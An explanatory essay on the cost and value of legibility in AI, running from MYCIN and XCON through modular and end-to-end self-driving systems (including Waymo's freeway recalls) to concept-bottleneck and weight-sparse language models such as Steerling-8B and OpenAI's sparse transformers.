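One of MYCIN's simplest rules puzzled William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975. It told the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. "I knew what all the words meant", Clancey (1993) recalls in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, but he didn't understand why the rule was correct. The rule exists because the drug builds up in developing bones and permanently discolors children's teeth. MYCIN did not contain this reason, so a user who typed WHY could not have learned it.

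Clancey found out how common the problem was when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medical students. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) describes two kinds of knowledge that the rules left out.

One thing the rules left out was their medical justification. Physicians who followed a rule often couldn't explain why it was correct, or could do so only slowly and tentatively, because they no longer needed the reason in ordinary cases. The reason matters in unusual cases. A physician who knows that tetracycline is withheld from young children because it stains their teeth can prescribe it when an infection threatens a child's life, while one who knows only the rule has no basis for making an exception. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) give another example, a rule for combining two antibiotics that doesn't mention that each makes the other more effective.

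The other was the strategy behind the order of the questions. Rule 535, which linked alcoholism to two causes of meningitis, applied only to patients older than 17. The rule's author had put the age condition before the alcoholism condition so that the program wouldn't ask whether a small child drank, but MYCIN stored them only as two conditions in a list. It also tried rules in numerical order, so it could ask about alcoholism before steroids, the subject of Rule 543, only because someone had entered Rule 535 first. A student who typed WHY would see the correct rule but might assume that a good diagnostician asks about alcohol before steroids.

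Even the certainty factors were less clear than they looked. Clancey found that the factors in rules about causes generally combined how likely a diagnosis was with how important it was not to overlook it, so a reader could follow every multiplication without knowing what the numbers measured.

MYCIN shows that a faithful explanation can still fail to give understanding. Its traces accurately described the program, but the program left out much of what its developers knew. That omission also made MYCIN harder to maintain. A physician new to the system could read the table that linked protein levels in spinal fluid to types of meningitis, but needed to know why the numbers were right before changing any of them.

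### Two attempts to put the reasons back

Clancey and Letsinger (1981) rebuilt MYCIN as NEOMYCIN, which separated medical facts from strategy. The new program had a classification of diseases, rules about what causes what, and general rules for conducting a diagnosis. Under one general rule, if two possible diagnoses differ in how the disease develops, the program should ask a question that tells them apart. MYCIN had often buried such principles in its medical rules. For example, 40 pairs of rules repeated the idea that a patient's history still counts, but for less, when the laboratory has found organisms.

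In a demonstration of NEOMYCIN, the user described a four-year-old boy with double vision. The program classed this as a neurological sign, added meningitis to its list of possibilities and prompted the user to enter how long the boy had had such signs. The user entered 13 days, which raised the score for chronic meningitis and lowered it for acute meningitis. MYCIN could not have started this way because it relied on a physician to suspect meningitis first. The demonstration used a simple version of NEOMYCIN with only one or two rules for most diagnoses, so it provides little evidence of accuracy.

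William Swartout, then at MIT, worked on a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slightly larger amounts. The program could translate its code into English, but Swartout shows in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that the result could confuse a physician. In one explanation, the program reported that it had added a thyroid condition to one list, removed it from another, and set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67. The lists were only bookkeeping, and the explanation did not give the medical reason for lowering the dose. Swartout compared the program to a cook who can bake a cake by following a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for.

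Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the program and record the reasons for each step. XPLAIN (Swartout, 1983) started with a goal, such as giving digitalis safely, and broke it into smaller steps until it reached working code. It drew on medical facts and general principles. One principle was to give less of a drug if the patient has a condition that makes the drug's harmful effects more likely. The facts included that high calcium, low potassium and too much digitalis can each cause a dangerous heart rhythm. From these, XPLAIN wrote code to check for high calcium and low potassium. When a physician asked why the program checked calcium, XPLAIN could trace that step back to the principle and the facts behind it.

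Both repairs made the systems easier to understand but more work to build. Clancey needed many hours with the original authors to untangle MYCIN's rules, and warned that asking experts to classify their own knowledge could be an extra burden. XPLAIN needed someone to write down the facts and principles before it could produce anything, and it rebuilt only the major parts of one existing program. Clancey later concluded that no way of writing down knowledge is enough to make a system a "glass box", because whether people can understand it also depends on how they work and what they already know.

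### XCON at Digital Equipment

The most famous commercial expert system was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation began using in 1980 to configure its computers. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University designed it, and it was originally called R1. Customers chose from thousands of parts, and sales staff often forgot a cable or ordered devices that wouldn't fit in the cabinet. XCON checked each order, added missing parts and worked out where everything should go. Estimates of its savings range from about $25 million to $40 million a year.

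XCON started with about 750 rules. In 1987 Soloway, Bachant and Jensen reported that it had grown to 6,200 rules and that about half of them changed every year. That is about 3,100 changes a year, or about 12 every working day.

Some of this work was unavoidable, because Digital kept introducing new products. A system that learned from past orders would have struggled with them too, since it would have had no orders to learn from, whereas an engineer could write a rule for a new disk drive from its specifications. But the changes were also getting harder to make. The effect of one rule could depend on which others had already run, and the rules didn't record these connections. Digital's staff had run into much the same problem as Clancey, and they responded by rewriting XCON using a new method called RIME ("R1's implicit made explicit").

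XCON saved Digital money for years despite the cost of maintaining it. Later programs for configuring products mostly replaced its kind of rule with constraints, which state what must be true of a valid order and leave the computer to find one. People can read constraints too, so unlike Stockfish's hand-written evaluation, XCON did not lose out to an opaque system.

### Weighing the causes

The effort needed to get knowledge out of experts was probably the most serious problem, since it affected almost every project. *The Computer and Clinical Decision Support* (1990) reports that INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosing diseases in general medicine, took 15 years to develop and covered about 600 diseases, or 40 a year. Systems also needed maintenance for as long as they were in use. XCON handled enough valuable orders to justify all this work, but many smaller projects had less to gain.

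Brittleness, a tendency to fail just outside the situations the rules cover, had the same origin. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik observe in *Expert Systems* (1986) that these systems often succeeded because of their narrow focus, and that critics blamed them for raising unrealistic expectations. Clancey gives the example of a fungal meningitis that appeared around San Francisco after unusual winds carried the fungus from an inland valley. A physician who understood how the disease spreads could work out what had happened, but MYCIN had no rule for it. Adding reasons, as NEOMYCIN and XPLAIN did, might have made systems less brittle, but would have required still more knowledge from experts.

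Hardware explains the timing of the crash better than it explains the decline of expert systems. Many companies ran expert systems on expensive computers built specially for the programming language Lisp. The market for these machines collapsed in 1987, when ordinary workstations could run the same software for much less. The collapse ruined several AI companies, but cheaper computing should have helped anyone who still wanted an expert system. XCON ran on Digital's own general-purpose machines, so Lisp hardware did not cause its maintenance problems.

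Statistical methods did more lasting damage to expert systems, though more slowly. In 1972, before MYCIN existed, de Dombal and colleagues in Leeds reported that a program using Bayes' theorem correctly diagnosed 91.8% of patients with acute abdominal pain, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor who saw each case. Yet in 1990 *The Computer and Clinical Decision Support* still described expert systems as dominant in its field, and their ability to explain themselves as a major attraction. Statistical methods gained ground as hospitals and companies collected more digital records, because a program that learns from records doesn't need an expert to spend years dictating rules. The change had come earlier in speech recognition, where people could never write down most of what they knew.

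Learning from data doesn't require giving up readability, as CORELS shows. The statistical methods replaced knowledge that people had entered by hand, which was usually also the part of the era's expert systems that people could read.

Transparency itself therefore seems to have played only a small part in the decline of these systems. Hiding the rules would not have made a MYCIN consultation any shorter, and it would have made XCON's thousands of yearly changes harder to make. Some of the trouble with both systems came from too little transparency, because people could read the rules but not the reasons for them or the connections between them.

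Readability did hold the systems back by limiting them to knowledge that experts could put into words. This mattered little in choosing antibiotics for meningitis, where MYCIN matched the specialists, or in configuring computers, where Digital's engineers had designed the parts and knew how they fitted together. It mattered much more in recognizing speech or images, which people do well without being able to say how.

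## Self-driving cars as a test of modular design

Driving relies on some knowledge that people can put into words and some that they can't. Anyone can write down that a car must stop at a red light, but few drivers could explain how they know that a pedestrian is about to step off the curb. Companies have built self-driving systems both as a series of readable stages and as a single trained network, so driving is a clear commercial contest between the two designs.

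### Four stages and what passes between them

The traditional design is a modular pipeline, in which each stage passes data to the next in a defined format, and engineers can inspect that data. Perception turns camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects. Prediction estimates where each object will go. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns the path into steering and braking.

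Suppose a car approaches a parked van with a child standing beside it. The pipeline might leave this invented record:

| Boundary | Data passed on | What an engineer can check | What the next stage never receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception to prediction | Pedestrian, 30 m ahead, 1 m from the lane, standing still | Whether the list matches the camera images | The child is watching a ball roll into the road |
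| Prediction to planning | 95% chance of staying put, 5% chance of stepping out | Whether pedestrians like this one step out about 5% of the time | Why the estimate is 5% |
| Planning to control | Stay in lane and slow from 25 to 20 mph | Whether the path is safe if the predictions are right | Whether the car is slowing for a child or a plastic bag |

An engineer can check control by comparing the planned path with the one the car took. If the car nearly hits a child, the record helps locate the fault. If the child is missing from the list of detected objects, the fault may be in perception. If the child is listed but was given only a 5% chance of stepping into the road, it may be in prediction.

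The last column shows the drawback of this convenience. Information about uncertainty can also be lost between modules. Suppose the perception module estimates a 40% chance that a shape behind the van is a person, but passes on only objects with a probability of at least 50%. The planner then receives an empty curb. If a person there would step out one time in 20, the chance of someone entering the road is 0.4 × 0.05 = 2%, which is easily enough to justify slowing down. Designers can fix this by passing on the 40% estimate, but they can't anticipate every detail that might matter, such as the ball.

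### The case for a single network

An end-to-end system is one network trained to go directly from raw input to final output. In its simplest form, it learns from recordings of human driving by minimizing

loss = Σ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖²

where yₜ is the position of the human-driven car t seconds later and ŷₜ is the position the network planned. The network can use any detail in the images that reduces this error, including details nobody has named. By contrast, a perception stage that engineers score on the share of objects it finds may lose as much for missing a parked car behind it as for missing the child.

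Tesla made the most prominent switch. Its software already used neural networks for perception, but relied on hand-written code for much of the driving. In the release notes for version 12, which reached customers in early 2024, Tesla said that a single network trained on millions of video clips had replaced more than 300,000 lines of code. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, later argued that human judgment is hard to write as code, such as when a driver must choose between a deep puddle and a brief detour into an empty oncoming lane. He also thought the boundaries between stages were hard to define. A car should wait for chickens that are crossing the road but go around geese that have settled there, and a list of positions and speeds has no obvious place for the birds' intentions. His reasoning is close to Sutton's argument against building in human knowledge.

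Waymo, which runs the leading robotaxi service, disagrees. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, says that "pure end-to-end systems are not able to meet our safety bar". He offered no test results in the interview, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would also protect its head start. But Waymo has also moved away from the old pipeline, gradually going from many specialized models to fewer, larger ones.

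### Readable parts inside a trained network

Several recent designs keep readable stages but train them together. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has stages for tracking objects, mapping the road, predicting motion, predicting which space will be occupied, and planning. Leaving out the weights on each term, its training objective is roughly

loss = L_track + L_map + L_motion + L_occupancy + L_plan

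The last term lets planning errors change the earlier stages, so perception learns to detect what the planner needs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes this as a conceptual turning point for the field. The other four terms tie each stage's output to labeled data, which helps prevent the mislabeled components that joint training could produce in the free-bus example.

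However, the stages communicate through queries, which are learned lists of numbers, as *End-To-End Planning of Autonomous Driving in Industry and Academia* (2024) explains. The network also converts the queries into boxes and tracks that people can read, but the stages don't communicate through these, so correcting a box on the screen wouldn't generally change the car's path. The occupancy forecast is an exception, because UniAD's final step uses it to push the path away from space predicted to be occupied.

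Waymo combines the two kinds of connection in a commercial system. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the parts of its model exchange learned embeddings (lists of numbers like UniAD's queries), and all the parts are trained together. The model also produces objects, their attributes and a map of the road in readable form. A slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) shows both objects and embeddings going to the part that chooses driving actions. A separate layer on the car then checks the chosen path. A language model adds information that a list of objects might miss. For instance, if a vehicle is on fire but the lane beside it is clear, the language model can prompt the car to turn around.

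Waymo's readable objects therefore help in checking its driving, but they don't contain all the information the driving is based on. Under the test Gao and colleagues proposed, the objects count as legible by design only to the extent that changing them changes the path. Waymo's account includes no figure for how much the path changes.

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional made part of an existing planner readable. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2024) describes the module they added, CW-Net, which is a concept bottleneck fitted to a trained system. CW-Net sits in the middle of the planner and predicts concepts such as "close to cyclist", which the final part of the planner must then use. The module learned from 130 million labeled scenes, according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when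 self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The team published the work in *Nature* in September 2026.

In one test on a private track, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner had recognized the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts indicated that it had not, which nobody could have learned by watching the car. The planner had chosen a path that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency braking system had stopped the car. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no input for cyclists, so the information never reached it.

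Kenny and colleagues found that CW-Net's driving scores were within 1% of the original planner's. But its concept labels were only 54% accurate. A label that misdescribes the road can still be faithful, because it can show what the planner relied on. But a safety driver who treats the labels as a description of the road would be misled almost half the time.

Nvidia's Alpamayo models, first released in late 2025, write a reason for a maneuver and then produce a path. In Nvidia's tests, this improved planning accuracy by up to 12% on difficult cases compared with a version that produced only the path. Nvidia also trained the model so that its reasons and actions agree more often, though agreement doesn't prove that the reason caused the action. In January 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the company's cars run a conventional, traceable system alongside the model, and that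 a separate evaluator selects which one drives.

### What the comparisons measure

Much of the research evidence comes from open-loop tests, which replay a recorded drive and measure how much the system's planned path differs from the human driver's. The system never controls the car, so its mistakes can't lead it into new situations. As of January 2024, UniAD's developers had tested it only this way. *TinyBEV* (2025) reports that UniAD couldn't run in real time even on high-end graphics processors, so it was also too slow to drive a car.

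Open-loop scores can be badly misleading. In 2023 Zhai, Feng and colleagues showed that a small network could match leading systems on an open-loop test using only a simple command and the car's recent motion, without camera images. In the same year Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues compared a rule-based planner with a learned one. The learned planner was much better at predicting where the human had driven, but when each planner controlled a simulated car, it scored only about 50 out of 100, while the rule-based planner scored above 90. Both planners received accurate lists of the objects around them, so the experiment did not test the effect of losing information in perception. Learned planners have since overtaken the rule-based planner in simulation.

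Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles on real roads without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. It estimates that human drivers in the same areas have 3.77. Over the full distance, Waymo's cars had about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,020, a reduction of 82%. Waymo did the analysis itself, but used crash reports that federal rules require. In a separate study covering about 50 million miles, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also concluded that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people.

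These figures are good evidence that Waymo's whole system is safe on city streets, but they can't show how much its readable parts contribute. Waymo's cars use lidar, radar and detailed maps, while Tesla relies on cameras and usually has a human supervising. The companies also drive in different places, and crash rates vary widely by city. In Waymo's comparison, the injury-crash rate for human drivers is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. The insurance researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for other self-driving companies because mileage was available only for Waymo, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*.

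### The freeway suspension

Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways, where its cars have repeatedly driven into construction zones. On May 18, 2026, seven of them drove between cones into Bay Area freeway lanes where construction was under way. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to its cars giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone.

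In a pipeline, those faults would be in different stages. Perception failed if the construction zone was missing from the readable output, and planning failed if the zone was there and the car drove in anyway. A reader of the filing can't tell which happened in each car, though Waymo's engineers may know, and "and/or" may mean only that the cars failed in different ways. The remedy covered both possibilities by improving recognition of construction zones, giving them higher priority and slowing the car when it might be in one.

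Waymo's cars returned to freeways on June 25. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the cars had eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. One car also tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, and the company then suspended freeway rides nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents. By the end of November it had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles but had not finished a fix.

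The first repair evidently wasn't enough. Waymo's design gives engineers readable outputs that can show them which stage to work on, but the stage that recognizes cones is itself a learned network, so a repair may not hold when the next crew arranges its cones differently. Waymo may have had a similar problem with school buses. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that federal investigators are asking whether a 2025 update failed to stop Waymo's cars from passing buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the update.

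In another fault, which was easier to describe, a Waymo car followed an officer's directions at an intersection, then lost sight of the officer when something blocked its view, and was in a collision. Waymo completed an update on November 6, before it filed the recall. Readable stages should help most with faults like this, where engineers can state what the system should have remembered, although a video of the collision might have been enough to diagnose this one.

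Readable outputs could also help Waymo persuade the regulator. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the department wants proof that the cars can reliably detect construction zones and respond to them. Waymo could test detection and response separately on recorded closures. A company with a purely end-to-end system could show only how often its car stayed out of construction zones, which matters more to road workers but gives less indication of what to fix.

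### What became of the pipeline

Self-driving cars now rely much less on hand-written driving code and strict pipelines. Modularity survives in systems with learned modules, which pass each other both outputs that people can read and signals that they can't. This makes the systems harder to understand. In the old design, an engineer could read the list of objects and know everything the perception module had passed to the planner. Waymo's design lets an engineer see what the system recognized, but not everything it acted on.

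To find out whether the remaining structure makes cars safer, a company would have to build three versions of one system. In the first, the planner would receive only readable objects. In the second, it would also receive embeddings. The third would use a network with no readable intermediate outputs. All three would need the same sensors, maps, training data, computing power and emergency braking, and the company would assign them to trips at random in the same cities. At Waymo's current injury-crash rate, each version would have to drive about 73 million miles for a comparison of two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving of crashes, or about 530 million miles to detect a 20% reduction. The company could learn sooner how well engineers can repair each version by giving them the same faults to fix and counting how often the faults return. It could start with closed-lane incidents,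 since Waymo had eleven in less than six weeks.

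## What legibility costs inside a language model

The drawbacks of legibility are easier to measure in a language model than in a car. Researchers can train two versions of a model, one with readable parts and one without, on the same text with the same computing power, and compare how well they predict missing words. Two groups have published such measurements, with very different results. The company Guide Labs found that routing a model's output through named concepts had little effect on its performance. Researchers at OpenAI found that making a model's internal workings simple enough to trace took 100 to 1,000 times as much computation.

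### Predicting through named concepts

Guide Labs started from the concept bottleneck, the same kind of layer as CW-Net in the driving planner. Koh and colleagues introduced it in 2020 for classification. The network works in two steps:

x → c → y

Here x is the input, c is a list of concept values and y is the prediction. One task was grading arthritis from knee X-rays. The first part of the network estimates features such as the size of bone spurs, and the second part predicts the grade from those estimates alone. A radiologist who thinks the network has overestimated the spurs can correct that value and get a new grade.

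Training requires labels for both the concepts and the final answers, and it penalizes errors in predicting either. Any fixed list of concepts leaves something out, which can reduce accuracy. Later designs therefore loosened the bottleneck, and one added unnamed concepts to capture what the named ones missed.

A concept's value can also carry information that its name doesn't cover, a problem called concept leakage. Suppose a bank's network gives "stable income" a value of 0.80 for married applicants and 0.83 for unmarried applicants with identical incomes. If a value of 1 is worth 100 points, the difference is 3 points, enough to lift an applicant from 98 to 101 and over the bank's cutoff. Someone reading the record would see only a slightly higher value for stable income. The arithmetic would be correct, and changing the value would change the decision, but the reader couldn't tell from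 the label that the value also reflected marital status.

Leakage happens because training rewards accurate predictions, and extra information makes them more accurate. Koh and colleagues could avoid much of this pressure by training the two parts separately and giving the second part the true concept labels.

### How Steerling-8B splits a score

A language model needs a much longer list of concepts than a model that reads knee X-rays. To build one for the 8-billion-parameter model Steerling-8B, Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million short passages, which produced about 14 million different tags. Software grouped similar tags, such as "missing pet" and "missing dog", then discarded incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, mostly topics. Another model used the library to label about 11 billion passages of training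 text.

The concept layer sits between the transformer, which does most of the computation, and the final step, which gives every possible token a score. It rewrites the transformer's output vector h as

h = k₁K₁ + k₂K₂ + … + kₙKₙ + u + ε

Each k is the strength of a named concept, between 0 and 1, and each K is the vector the model learned for that concept. The vector u combines concepts from about 100,000 that the model learned without labels. The residual ε is whatever remains. In the finished model, at most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts contribute to each token.

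Because the final step is linear, the score of a token y splits in the same way:

score(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y) + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y holds the final step's weights for that token. Suppose the text so far is "The bank refused the loan because of a late", and the candidate is "payment". With invented numbers, the split might be:

| Part | Strength | Effect at full strength | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
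| Consumer credit | 0.9 | 4.0 | 3.6 |
| Legal disputes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Informal tone | 0.4 | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Unnamed concepts | | | 2.1 |
| Residual | | | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | | **7.0** |

A token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. If "train" scores 5.0 and "payment" scores 7.0, then "payment" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "train". Halving the strength of "consumer credit" and leaving the other parts alone lowers the score of "payment" to 5.2. If that concept has no effect on "train", "payment" is then only about 1.2 times as likely.

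The split is exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the parts would add up even if the concepts were meaningless. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that a large residual would make the split useless in practice. To discourage a large residual, they randomly dropped parts of it during training, at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later, so that the model had to rely more on the concepts.

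### The scaling experiment

To find out what the concept layer cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models across three orders of magnitude of computation. One family consisted of ordinary models that predict text from left to right. Another used diffusion, in which a model fills in hidden tokens and can do so in any order within a block. The other two families added the concept layer to each of these designs. At each of four computing budgets, the researchers tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest achievable loss, a measure of prediction error. They then fitted

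lowest loss = a × C^α

where C is the amount of computation. Without concepts, ten times as much computation lowered the loss by about 13% in the left-to-right models and 11% in the diffusion models. With concepts, it lowered the loss by about 15% in both.

Models with concepts probably seem to improve faster with scale because, as Madsen and colleagues explain, the concept library is the same size in every model and so burdens the small ones most. The concept layer makes up about 89% of the parameters in the smallest models but only 4% in Steerling-8B. Taken literally, the faster improvement would mean that models with concepts eventually overtake ordinary ones. The researchers instead conclude that concepts impose a small, fixed offset on each design rather than a penalty that grows with scale.

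This is the best direct evidence so far against the claim that legible models always fall behind as models grow. It suggests a model with concepts may need only a constant multiple of an ordinary model's computation, but the fitted curves are too uncertain to establish that. For the left-to-right models, the fitted loss with unlimited parameters and data is 1.86 without concepts and 1.19 with them. That limit should depend mostly on how predictable the text is, so concepts shouldn't lower it by a third. The 90% confidence intervals for the two estimates overlap slightly.

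A curve fitted to the small models predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, close to the actual 2.72. Guide Labs can therefore forecast fairly well how a larger model with a concept layer will perform. But it compared Steerling-8B with other developers' models rather than with an otherwise identical model without the concept layer, so its estimate of how much the layer hurts performance at that size is an extrapolation.

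### Benchmark scores

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about 11% below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size, though its developers used between a half and a sixteenth as much computation. It beat Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and trailed OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The comparison models date from 2023 to early 2025, and today's leading models are far more capable than any of them.

The gap widened after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6%, about 26% below the 45.4% average of five of the same competitors. The competitors also differed in their data and training methods, so this gap doesn't measure how much the concepts lower performance either.

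Some of Steerling's weakness came from mistakes unrelated to legibility. Late in its main training run, the schedule hid so many tokens that the model had little context to learn from, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell about a quarter from its peak. The training text also contained too little mathematics and code. A shorter run that corrected these problems raised the MMLU score from 29.8% to 46.4% and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%. A team with more experience with this design could probably close more of the gap.

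### How much of Steerling is readable

After that corrective run, concepts accounted for 87.6% of the output scores by size of contribution, and the residual for the other 12.4%. Instruction tuning reduced the residual's share to 10.7%. However, the concepts' share includes unnamed concepts. In the loan example above, concepts account for 6.0 of the 7.0 points, or 86%, but named concepts account for only 3.9, or 56%. Guide Labs' headline figure therefore doesn't show how much of Steerling's output comes from concepts in the library.

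Madsen and colleagues also tried removing the residual from a smaller model so that the whole prediction would go through concepts, but performance fell so much that they kept the residual. The small offset in the scaling experiment is therefore the performance lost by making a model partly legible. A model that used only named concepts would presumably lose more.

The researchers showed nine annotators lists of words typical of 100 concepts from the library, without the concepts' names, and asked whether each list formed a recognizable idea. The annotators judged the lists recognizable in 55% of responses, borderline in 27% and incoherent in 17%. Eight annotators then rated possible names for 34 of the concepts on a scale from 1 to 5. The library's names averaged 3.98, compared with 3.50 for names that other annotators had written and 2.72 for the names of similar but wrong concepts.

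This is good evidence that the names suit the text, but it doesn't show that people can use them to understand Steerling, because the annotators never had to predict what the model would write or what changing a concept would do. An AI judge compared each concept's name with the words the concept promotes in the trained model, and gave an average score of 3.77 out of 5.

Changing the concepts directly has worked only moderately well. In an early version of Steerling, about a third of the tested concepts never became active, no matter how hard the researchers pushed them. After they added training to fix this, the average score for how strongly a chosen concept appeared in the text rose from 1.07 to 1.25 out of 2, and the text's quality scored 1.06. In the early version, describing the concept in the prompt had scored lower for the concept's presence (0.91) but higher for quality (1.59).

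Leakage is also possible. During the main training run, the researchers often replaced the model's estimated concept strengths with the true labels, which limits how much hidden information the strengths can usefully carry. They later phased this out because a model in use has no true labels. None of their four interpretability measures would directly reveal leakage. A direct test would be to train a probe to predict something like an author's gender from the strengths of unrelated concepts, then change those strengths to see whether the model was using the information.

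Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim that people can understand the entire model. They also note that they fixed the library before training and didn't use reinforcement learning. Guide Labs sells access to Steerling through a product called Clarity, so it has a commercial interest in showing that legibility requires little sacrifice.

### Making the computation itself simpler

Steerling's concept layer doesn't show how the transformer arrived at a strength of 0.9 for "consumer credit". Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make that kind of computation readable. They reasoned that a neuron with a few connections would be much easier to follow than one with thousands. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every part of the model to zero, and gradually lowered the number they kept. In the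 sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

OpenAI researchers trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, or set of connected parts, that could do the task when they froze everything else at its average value. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, performance on its task collapsed, which showed that the model depended on it.

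One circuit closes strings. In Python, a programmer can put text between single or double quotation marks but must use the same kind at both ends. The circuit needs only 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive value for a double mark and a negative value for a single one.
2. In a later layer, an attention head, which copies information from earlier tokens, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text.
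3. A positive value makes the model favor a double mark, and a negative value makes it favor a single one.

Suppose the attention head gives the opening mark a score of 5 and each of three other tokens a score of 0. It weights tokens in proportion to e raised to their scores, so the opening mark gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 3), or about 98% of the weight. If the second neuron's value is +1 for a double mark, the head copies about +0.98, and the model closes the string correctly.

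The researchers used another circuit to predict a mistake. The model measures how deeply one list is nested inside another by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 give only 0.02. The researchers therefore expected the model to get the depth wrong in long lists, and it did. Long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting behavior that nobody had observed is strong evidence that the explanation was faithful.

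### The price of sparse models

The researchers spent about one person-day on each of the three circuits they examined closely, which they had chosen because they looked simple. At that rate, explaining 10,000 behaviors would take one person about 40 years. Even in these circuits, some parts were also used elsewhere in the model. The circuit for counting brackets used six channels with 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that they could have traced it without already knowing the task.

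The larger drawback is the computation required. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If better algorithms halved the computation needed for a given result every year, a sparse model would be about 7 to 10 years behind an ordinary one.

Much of this penalty comes from hardware. Graphics chips work fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits for block multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations a second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible circuits. Better software could recover some of the loss. But even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, so the researchers think sparse models can never be as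 efficient as dense ones, and don't expect them to match the most capable models.

The researchers hope to use sparse models, which are designed to be understood, to explain ordinary models after they are built. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one and learned a translation between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to produce a single quotation mark. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

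### Follow-up work in 2026

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have describable jobs. They removed one weight at a time, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight mattered. To test a rule, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied and calculated

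recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in loss ÷ increase from removing the weight everywhere)

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts the increase to 0.0002. That recovers 0.8 of the increase, above the required 0.75. The weight must also make little difference where the rule doesn't apply, and the rule can't cover more than half the text.

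In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero weights had a short description that held reliably on new text. In a pair of models with the same design, the share was 9.6% for the sparse one and 1.5% for the ordinary one. Sparsity helped, but most of the nonzero weights still had no reliable short description. The results depend a lot on how strict the test is. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a conference abstract that appears to describe the same study, gives 17% to 35% for sparse models and 5% to 9% for ordinary ones. Those figures match what Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found when they tested each description on one new sample of text instead of ten.

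Measurements of circuits have a similar weakness. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) studied how much such findings depend on the method, using models trained at five levels of sparsity. Its main sparse model kept a quarter of its weights, while OpenAI's sparsest models kept about one in a thousand.

Scale is also a problem. OpenAI's researchers reported difficulty keeping sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a review from a year later, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), still describes the same limit.

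### Why the two costs are so different

Guide Labs and OpenAI made trade-offs to gain different kinds of understanding. If Steerling had to close a Python string, its concept layer might show that a concept such as "Python programming" raised the score of a double quotation mark, but not how the model kept track of which mark opened the string. OpenAI's circuit shows how a model keeps track of the opening mark.

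The concept layer reduces the model's capability only slightly because the transformer can still use all its internal connections, and information that doesn't fit the named concepts can pass through the unnamed ones or the residual. Sparse training removes nearly all the connections throughout the model, including many that would have made it more capable.

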